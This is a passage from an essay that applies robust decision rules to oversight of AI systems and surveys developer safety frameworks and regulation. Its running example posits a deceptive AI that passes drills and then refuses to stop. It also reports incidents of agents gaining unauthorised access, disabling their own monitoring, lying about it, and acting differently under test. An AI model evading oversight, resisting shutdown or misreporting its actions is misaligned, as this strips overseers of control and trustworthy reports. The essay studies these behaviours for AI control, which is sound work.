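A robust stop therefore can't depend on the AI's consent. The overseer should control the computers and credentials the AI uses, and should independently confirm that the AI has stopped. By the 3/n rule, about 300 drills without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. But if the stop requires the AI's cooperation, C could pass all 300 and refuse the first real order. Drills are better evidence for a stop that cuts off power and access, because they test equipment that behaves the same way under every hypothesis.

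## What excessive caution costs and how to reduce it

Tight permissions, frequent checks and well-tested fallbacks reduce the value an overseer gets from an AI that turns out to be aligned. The overseer can weigh these measures by comparing the nominal value given up (the expected payoff under the best estimate) with the worst-case value gained. In the invented example with A, B and C, each step towards a safer policy adds less protection than the step before.

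| Step | Nominal value given up | Worst-case value gained | Gain per unit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy to limited permissions | 6.3 | 900 | 143 |
| Limited permissions to human approval | 36.45 | 90 | 2.5 |
| Human approval to no deployment | 39.05 | 10 | 0.26 |

The first step gives up little for the protection it provides, while the last gives up everything the AI would still contribute to avoid a loss of 10. Under maximin, an overseer takes all three steps because any gain in the worst case justifies any loss in the other cases. An overseer can also give up too much by using an uncertainty set that is larger than the evidence requires, or a rectangular set, which includes the case where everything goes wrong at once.

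### Sets that are too large

An oversized set can make a policy worse even in bad cases. Lobo and colleagues measured the return that each policy met or exceeded under 95% of a separate sample of plausible models. On the inventory problem described earlier, this return was 458 for their direct method, 199 for a credible region that limits the largest single error in the probabilities, and zero for sets based on Hoeffding's inequality, an all-purpose statistical bound. On a five-state problem about a swimmer in a river, however, the credible regions came within 2% of the direct method, so how much an oversized set lowers the return depends heavily on the problem.

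Tighter Bayesian sets and learning during deployment both reduce excessive caution. An overseer can also shrink the set of distributions to guard against by judging which hypotheses are more likely than others. Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2019), in *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints*, note that the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball may put all its probability on a single outcome. This is implausible in practice, and guarding against it can needlessly reduce performance. Their method adds an expert's knowledge of which outcomes are more likely, for example that high demand for a product is more likely than low demand.

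Suppose an overseer can't assign probabilities but is confident that A is at least as likely as B, and B at least as likely as C. The weight of C can't exceed one third. Over all weightings that respect this order, the lowest expected payoff is −293 for full autonomy, 10 for limited permissions and 22 for human approval. The overseer therefore chooses human approval instead of no deployment, without picking a radius. After the 500 clean tests, C is more likely than B, so the order has to change. Human approval is still the best choice, but its lowest expected payoff falls to 15.

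### When everything goes wrong at once

Denton warns that rectangular sets lead to "overly-protective policies", though without measuring how much they lose.

A well-known remedy from linear optimisation is to plan for only a limited number of things going wrong together. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let each uncertain number vary within a known range but assume that at most Γ of them reach their worst values. In one example, a planner chooses among 200 items of cargo with a total weight limit of 4,000, and each item's weight could be off by up to 10%. If the planner ignores the uncertainty, the chosen cargo is worth 5,592. Assuming that every item is as heavy as possible reduces that value by 5.5%, to 5,283. Setting Γ at about 37 reduces it by only 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is then at most 0.57%. Researchers have since applied similar limits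 to robust MDPs.

Suppose an AI works in ten departments, earning 10 in each where it behaves well and losing 20 in each where it misbehaves. If it misbehaves in Γ departments, the total is 100 − 30Γ. A rectangular set allows it to misbehave in all ten, for a total of −200, so the overseer would not deploy it. If the set allows it to misbehave in at most three, the worst case is a gain of 10. If the AI had an independent 5% chance of misbehaving in each department, the chance of it misbehaving in more than three would be about 0.1%.

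Bertsimas and Sim's probability bound also assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for cargo weights. But one AI has the same goals in every department, so under C it could misbehave in all ten. A limit on the number of failures therefore suits ordinary mistakes with unrelated causes, and the overseer should treat C as a separate hypothesis to which the limit doesn't apply.

### Criteria between the average and the worst case

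Even with a well-chosen set, an overseer who looks only at the worst case ignores how a policy performs in the other cases. In the autonomy example, permanent supervision does worse by 79 if A is true and better by 46 if B is true, and maximin selects it however likely A is. Several other criteria take more of the possible outcomes into account.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a criterion that looks for the highest payoff y that a policy can reach with a required probability:

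max over π and y of y, subject to Pr(U(π, h) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 gives the median. In the example with A, B and C, limited permissions rank first at δ = 5% because they have a 99% chance of being worth at least 50. But the criterion doesn't account for anything below the cut-off, so limited permissions would still rank first if they lost a billion under C instead of 100.

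Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of such losses by averaging over the worst share α of cases, as the risk-averse planner described earlier does. Its formula is

max over b of [ b − E[max(b − U(π, h), 0)]/α ].

This is the same as a robust problem with bounded likelihood ratios:

min over w of Σ w(h)U(π, h), subject to 0 ≤ w(h) ≤ ŵ(h)/α.

The adversary can multiply the weight of any hypothesis by at most 1/α, and the weights must still add up to 1. At α = 5%, the weight on C can rise from 1% to 20%, with the other 80% on B. Human approval is then worth 26, limited permissions 20 and full autonomy −184. As in a KL ball, a hypothesis with zero weight in the best estimate stays at zero.

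Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, mix CVaR with the ordinary average:

(1 − λ)E[U(π, h)] + λCVaR_α[U(π, h)].

They show that the mixture can also be written as a robust problem, in which each weight must lie between (1 − λ)ŵ(h) and (1 − λ + λ/α)ŵ(h). The lower limit prevents the adversary from giving the good cases zero weight. With α at 5% and λ at 50%, limited permissions score 48, human approval 33 and full autonomy −51.

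The table shows the settings at which each policy wins. The mixture uses α = 5%.

| Criterion | Full autonomy | Limited permissions | Human approval | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile (δ) | 10% or more | 1% to 10% | Never | Below 1% |
| CVaR (α) | Above 68.5% | 7% to 68.5% | 1.3% to 7% | Below 1.3% |
| Mixture (λ) | Below 3% | 3% to 86% | Above 86% | Never |

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik tested the mixture on a simulated pest-control problem with 51 states and 300 recorded transitions. A policy based on the average model had the highest mean return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. A policy based on credible regions was safer but had a lower mean return and still risked rare, large losses. The mixture gave a better trade-off between average and bad-case returns. They also proved that, if the starting probabilities are right, the best policy's true value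 is on average at least as high as its predicted value, which avoids the optimizer's curse.

The second test, on cancer treatment, gave less clear results. Increasing λ improved bad-case returns on the sampled models used for training, but not consistently on new models. An overseer therefore can't assume that a higher λ gives more protection against hypotheses outside the sample.

### Aiming for a target

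Robust satisficing avoids the need to choose a radius. The overseer instead chooses a target τ, the lowest expected payoff that would be acceptable. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, look for the decision that best attains the target even when the true distribution differs from the estimate. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) explains that this approach tolerates a larger shortfall under a distribution that is further from the estimate. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, define a policy's fragility as the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

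Σ w(h)U(π, h) ≥ τ − k · d(w, ŵ) for every weighting w.

The overseer picks the policy with the lowest fragility. In the running example, the target is 60 and distance is measured by total variation. For full autonomy, the shortfall per unit of distance is largest when the adversary moves all of A's 90% to C. The expected payoff is then 81.8 − 1100 × 0.9 = −908.2, which is 968.2 below the target. Dividing by 0.9 gives a fragility of about 1,076. The same calculation gives about 163 for limited permissions. Human approval has infinite fragility because its expected payoff is only 39.05 even under the best estimate, which is already below the target. The overseer therefore picks limited permissions.

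A target can be easier to justify than a radius. Saday and colleagues give the example of diabetic patients who choose insulin doses by estimating the carbohydrates in their meals. The distribution of their errors is hard to determine, but doctors know which blood glucose levels are safe.

In tests on portfolio and lot-sizing problems, Long and colleagues found that satisficing solutions performed better on new data than robust optimisation did. Ramachandra (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, cites similar results from supervised learning, where satisficing generally did better when both the target and the size of the uncertainty set were chosen by cross-validation. An overseer could use cross-validation for ordinary errors but not for C, because there are no test data on what C does after release.

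An ambitious target can also lead to the most fragile policy. If the overseer raises the target from 75 to 76, limited permissions no longer reach it under the best estimate, and full autonomy becomes the only option. For targets above zero and up to 39, human approval ranks first.

A policy can also have a good expected payoff but lead to disaster under one hypothesis. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead limits how far the actual outcome can miss the target, in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. This limit may suit an overseer better than an expected payoff, since only one hypothesis about the deployed AI is true.

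### Why the worst case is easier to compute

When oversight lasts many periods, the criterion also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) proves that value iteration works for very few criteria besides the worst case.

One theorem identifies which criteria for evaluating a policy satisfy a Bellman equation when the transition kernel (the probabilities of moving between states) is random. Each criterion scores a policy from its expected returns under the possible kernels. The equation must hold in every problem where the kernel's rows for different states are independent and the set of possible kernels is convex. The theorem covers non-constant criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of returns and never go down when returns go up. If one unknown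 kernel applies throughout, only the worst case and the best case meet this requirement. If a new kernel is drawn independently each period, the average also meets it. Percentiles and conditional value at risk (CVaR) don't meet it in either case.

A small example shows why the average fails when the kernel is fixed. Suppose a deployment earns 1 each period and then continues with probability X, where X is fixed but equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average value is

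1 + ½ · ½ + ¼ · ⅓ + … = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

A Bellman equation would instead combine the average chance of continuing, ½, with the average value of a new deployment, 1.386, which gives 1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 ≈ 1.347. This is too low because it values a surviving deployment the same as a new one, even though a deployment that survives its first period is more likely to have a high X.

With a fixed kernel, maximising the average, a percentile, or the mixture from Lobo and colleagues' 2020 paper is NP-hard. Benyamine and colleagues mention several ways around the theorem. A planner can add information to the state, which makes the problem larger, or improve the policy directly by gradient methods. It can also reapply a risk measure at every step, which restores the Bellman equation but makes the criterion harder to interpret.

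An overseer whose decision problem is small may not need any of these, because a computer can evaluate every fixed rule under each hypothesis and rank the rules by any criterion. The overseer then doesn't have to plan only for the worst case to keep the computation manageable.

### When caution makes an AI less safe

Safeguards can also backfire if people ignore them or turn them off. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt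 the agent more often, so some may be supervising it differently.

Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a week, of which ten are harmful. If reviewers have to approve every action and miss half of the harmful ones because they are tired, they stop five. If they review only the 100 riskiest actions, which include eight of the harmful ones, and catch 90% of those eight, they stop about seven.

False alarms can have a similar effect. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of research on prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. The minimax alarm threshold from the section on monitoring could lead to the same behaviour. If the AI misbehaves in 1% of cases, only about 1 in 42 alarms at this threshold is real, compared with about 1 in 5 at the best threshold for that base rate. The minimax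 threshold flags 96% of misconduct, while the other flags 44%. But if reviewers act on fewer than 46% of the minimax threshold's alarms, they catch less misconduct than they would by acting on every alarm at the other threshold.

Users may also move to a less guarded tool if the approved AI is too slow. If that tool has the same payoffs as full autonomy and 10% of the work moves to it, the payoff of human approval under C falls from −10 to −109, which is worse than the −100 from limited permissions. An overseer should therefore calculate a policy's payoff from how people will behave under it, including how they might avoid it.

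### Should the worst case decide?

The case for maximin is strongest when harm is irreversible. An organisation can recover and learn from an ordinary loss, but not from one that ends it. An expected-value calculation can account for this by counting everything the loss would destroy, so irreversibility justifies maximin only when there is also no reliable probability for the loss.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The rule is appropriate when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. In the running example, an overseer probably does care about gaining 80 instead of nothing, so the conditions don't support refusing to deploy. They better support withholding some individual permissions.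 Letting an AI delete the only backups, for example, would save only a little storage but could do irreversible harm.

John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) objects that maximin lets very unlikely outcomes determine choices. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious job there and a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, a person following maximin would take the tedious job, however small the risk. C prevents deployment in the running example for the same reason.

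Unlikely hypotheses can also support opposite decisions. Suppose H includes another unlikely hypothesis, under which the system the AI would replace fails and causes a loss of 2,000. Deploying the AI under any of the policies would prevent that loss. Maximin then selects human approval instead of no deployment.

One reply is to count only realistic threats, as Gardiner proposes. But deciding which threats are realistic may require judging their probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, similarly ask whether the appeal of robust satisficing depends on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. They also question why a decision maker should settle for a satisfactory result instead of optimising while taking robustness into account. A defender of maximin could answer that a threat is realistic if there is a known way for it to arise. C arguably meets this standard,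 since researchers have trained models to behave differently when they recognise a test. But those results don't show how likely C is to arise in ordinary training.

Another reply is to limit the influence of unlikely hypotheses instead of excluding them. CVaR at α = 5% can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most one in 50 million, which is too low to affect the choice in the example. But CVaR requires a best estimate of C's probability, which defenders of maximin say the overseer doesn't have. A small error in the estimate can change the choice. At the same α, the overseer should choose human approval if C's probability is above about 0.7%, and limited permissions if it is slightly lower. The overseer can make the choice depend less on this estimate by first banning any action that risks irreversible harm for little benefit, which makes the remaining policies less dangerous under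 C.

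## How developers and governments now set safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when an AI is safe enough to train, use internally or release. Each company has to settle what evidence it needs, which possibilities to plan for, which safeguards follow and who decides, though none of the frameworks contains a payoff table like the one for A, B and C.

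### Anthropic: separate claims about separate hypotheses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, and version 3.4 took effect in July. It recommends that when an AI has wide access to sensitive systems and enough capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible, its developer make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first, it may be enough to argue that the AI lacks the ability. As that becomes harder to defend, the developer needs monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that the AI isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, partly because AIs may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

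Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the argument about the company's own AIs. It divides misalignment into types and makes separate claims about each. This is the closest any of the three developers comes to stating a set H.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
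| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |

(A further claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.)

Known misalignment resembles B. Anthropic reported in a spring risk summary that an AI was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they did. C would belong to one of the two kinds of unknown misalignment, depending on how widely its other goals affect its behaviour.

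The safeguards are weakest against pervasive misalignment, so the low overall rating depends on that hypothesis being improbable. An overseer following maximin would look only at the last column and not be satisfied with "somewhat likely".

The judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker claims. Experience with earlier AIs and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely", while experiments with adversarial training and an examination of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". If each claim alone would divide the odds of misalignment by five, all four would divide them by 625 if independent, but could divide them by only about five if they share a flaw, such as relying on tests that C would pass.

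The safeguards include automated monitoring of internal use, review of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that block some actions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AIs pose similar risks anyway.

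In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its AIs gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, and a wider search of 481 million found no others as severe. Raising the rating because of uncertainty is like enlarging an ambiguity set, but the rating has no number attached, so outsiders cannot tell how much the set grew.

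### The 2025 decision to assume that safeguards were needed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the AI needed them. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it could no longer clearly rule out the need, because the AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The uncertainty was about a dangerous capability rather than the AI's goals.

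The decision is still a clear example of acting on a set. Suppose the protections cause a loss of 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 if they were needed. The worst outcome is −1 with protections and −100 without them, so an overseer using maximin would adopt them. An overseer using minimax regret would too, because the largest possible regret is 1 with protections and 99 without. Protections also have the higher expected value if the probability of need is above 1%, so an overseer had to choose between the rules only if the need was very improbable.

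Anthropic had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. If it had not, the same reasoning would have required more expensive measures or a delay.

The same argument is harder to make about an AI's goals than about its capabilities. A filter on conversations about weapons works the same way whether or not the AI could help build one, and further tests can show what the AI can do. No safeguard against hidden goals is as narrow and imposes as little burden, and testing may never settle whether an AI is like A or C.

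Anthropic came closer to applying the approach to an AI's goals in February 2026. At the time, its policy required it to make a case about misalignment risks once an AI crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that ruling this out was becoming difficult and too subjective. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had first done with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Publishing a report is a weaker precaution than adding safeguards, because the AI's permissions stay the same unless someone acts on the report.

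### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next capability level. From 2024 it also had to make an affirmative case that each AI was far enough from the capability thresholds, so doubt was a reason to apply safeguards.

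The new policy keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but for future capabilities it describes the argument a developer should make instead of listing controls. Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to follow alone. It promises to delay in two situations involving AI that can automate AI research: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when every competitor with such an AI can make a strong case for safety. It can still choose to pause at other times.

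The threshold for automated research also now counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it has been, so a crossing must be shown rather than ruled out. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers the August report. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the AIs of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the reasoning of 2025, a plausible crossing would have been enough to act on. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

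Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. If one developer pauses and others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research. In the running example, this changes the value of not deploying. But if a rival's AI would do the same harm whatever Anthropic did, that harm would lower the payoff of every policy under C by the same amount, and the choice under each of the three rules would not change. The argument works only if Anthropic's continued development reduces the harm that rivals do. That may be true, but it depends on how other companies behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

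Anthropic has since been more cautious than these promises might suggest. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a release in November and limited employees' use of the AI while it improved safeguards. Anthropic may extend the delay in January if progress is unsatisfactory.

### OpenAI: capability levels and reported incidents

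OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI classes an AI's dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical" and sets safeguards accordingly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

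Under the framework, OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk AI if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance they must provide. Without a specified level, two people could apply the framework to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the older document as the foundation.

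Several incidents in 2026 showed that this process could miss problems. In one, described by OpenAI and quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited, monitored internal use. The usual evaluations before deployment had not captured this behavior, which is a good argument for staged release.

In August, after an unreleased AI reached outside systems during cybersecurity testing, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment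 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour.

Two further cases became public in October. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an AI pursues its task too hard, but had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence is a version of B, while the main alternative is a version of C in which the AI wants less monitoring for its own purposes.

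An overseer can have reason to withdraw an AI's autonomy before knowing which explanation of its behaviour is right, even when the benign one is much more likely. Suppose the AI in the running example weakens its monitoring, which A would never do and which B and C are equally likely to do. Ruling out A raises the probability of C from 1% to 10%, although B remains nine times as likely as C. Full autonomy then has an expected value of −82, compared with 35 for limited permissions and 30.5 for human approval. If the behaviour is more than 1.5 times as likely under C as under B, human approval has the highest expected value.

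### Google DeepMind: abilities in place of goals

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats misalignment together with the ability to automate machine-learning research. The company sets a level for an AI's stealth and situational awareness (roughly, how well it could evade oversight and how well it understands its own circumstances) rather than for its goals.

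An AI that can't evade oversight can do little covert harm whatever it wants, so the same argument covers A, B, C and hypotheses nobody has thought of. Anthropic's claim that its AIs are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities works in the same way. But the argument fails once an AI can evade oversight, which is when its goals start to matter most. It also requires tests that an AI can't deliberately fail.

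Before a general release, Google DeepMind's developers prepare a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it. ConductAtlas's summary of this process adds that some monitoring tools are still in development. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so someone has to state that the remaining risk is acceptable. A critique titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

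### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic has opened its reports to the most detailed outside review, with mixed results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Given this finding, the weights the report assigns to different possibilities need wider margins of error, even if its conclusion is right.

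The terms of a review limit what readers can learn from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

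Reviews before a release are quicker and narrower. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and a few tests of its own over ten business days. Such a review could help establish that an AI lacks dangerous abilities, but it would not distinguish A from C. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with what it calls "employee-like access".

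### Which decision rules these practices resemble

| Practice | Closest rule | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 safeguards | Act unless the need can be ruled out | How improbable a need must be to count as ruled out |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Expected value, in words | Weights and payoffs |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Threshold on capability | How reliable the safeguards must be |
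| Google DeepMind's stealth level | Worst case over goals below the level, threshold above it | Which goals to plan for above the level |

No developer uses maximin for the whole decision. If the set of hypotheses included one like C, maximin would rule out any release, as in the running example.

The numbers in the frameworks describe harm and capability. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an AI that could replace all of the company's research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Its risk reports describe probabilities with phrases like "very unlikely". In the running example, the expected-value rule switches from full autonomy to limited permissions when C's probability passes about 1.7%, and readers could disagree about whether "very unlikely" means more or less than that.

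None of the three frameworks specifies a radius or quantifies the benefits lost through caution. Anthropic comes closest to the second, because it must explain in each risk report why the benefits justify the risks. A developer could improve on this without revealing trade secrets by publishing a break-even probability, the probability of severe hidden misalignment above which it would withdraw the AI or tighten its permissions. Critics could then argue about whether the evidence supports a lower figure, which is easier than arguing about a qualitative term.

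### Requiring caution by law

Governments have so far mostly built on the developers' own frameworks. GovAI names laws in California, New York and the European Union that draw on them. The White House has also drawn up a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, but it isn't releasing it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders can't check which possibilities it covers.

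Stronger proposals would take some decisions away from developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours blocking the training and deployment of new AIs until suitable safeguards exist, and suggests that Congress let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. He prefers making progress conditional on safeguards to limiting computing power because it rewards companies for building safer technology. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI helps to build its successor. Anthropic is experimenting with a two-week wait.

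Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous AIs, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm their AIs unintentionally do to others. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

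The best argument for such laws is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its AI might do. In the running example, a developer that bore only a tenth of the losses under C would keep full autonomy until C's probability reached about 15%, instead of 1.7%. Liability could correct this for losses that a company could pay for, but only a rule that applies beforehand can help with a catastrophe larger than its assets. Commercial pressure is another argument for such laws. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its public offering in November, a day after the release of a statement, now with over 1,000 signatories, criticising its risk-taking.

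David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Supporters can reply that a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, but the objection is a good reason not to let the companies choose the evidence and thresholds. Another objection is that a weak federal law could displace stronger state laws. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged an earlier leaked draft from Anthropic not clearly better than passing no law. According to Transformer, none of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

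Waiting periods also delay an AI's benefits, and their value depends on how the overseer uses the time. If a 60-day wait loses a sixth of the value an AI would produce under A or B, and an audit during the wait catches a share d of AIs like C, then waiting before granting full autonomy has an expected value of 76.5 − 10(1 − d). Limited permissions without a wait have an expected value of 75.5, so the wait is better only if the audit catches more than 90% of AIs like C. Audits of planted goals have not come close to that rate on difficult targets. A law that let developers start at once with limited permissions, and required strong evidence before each extension, would often lose less value than a fixed wait. The exception is when an AI could do irreversible harm even with limited permissions, such as one that helps train its successor.
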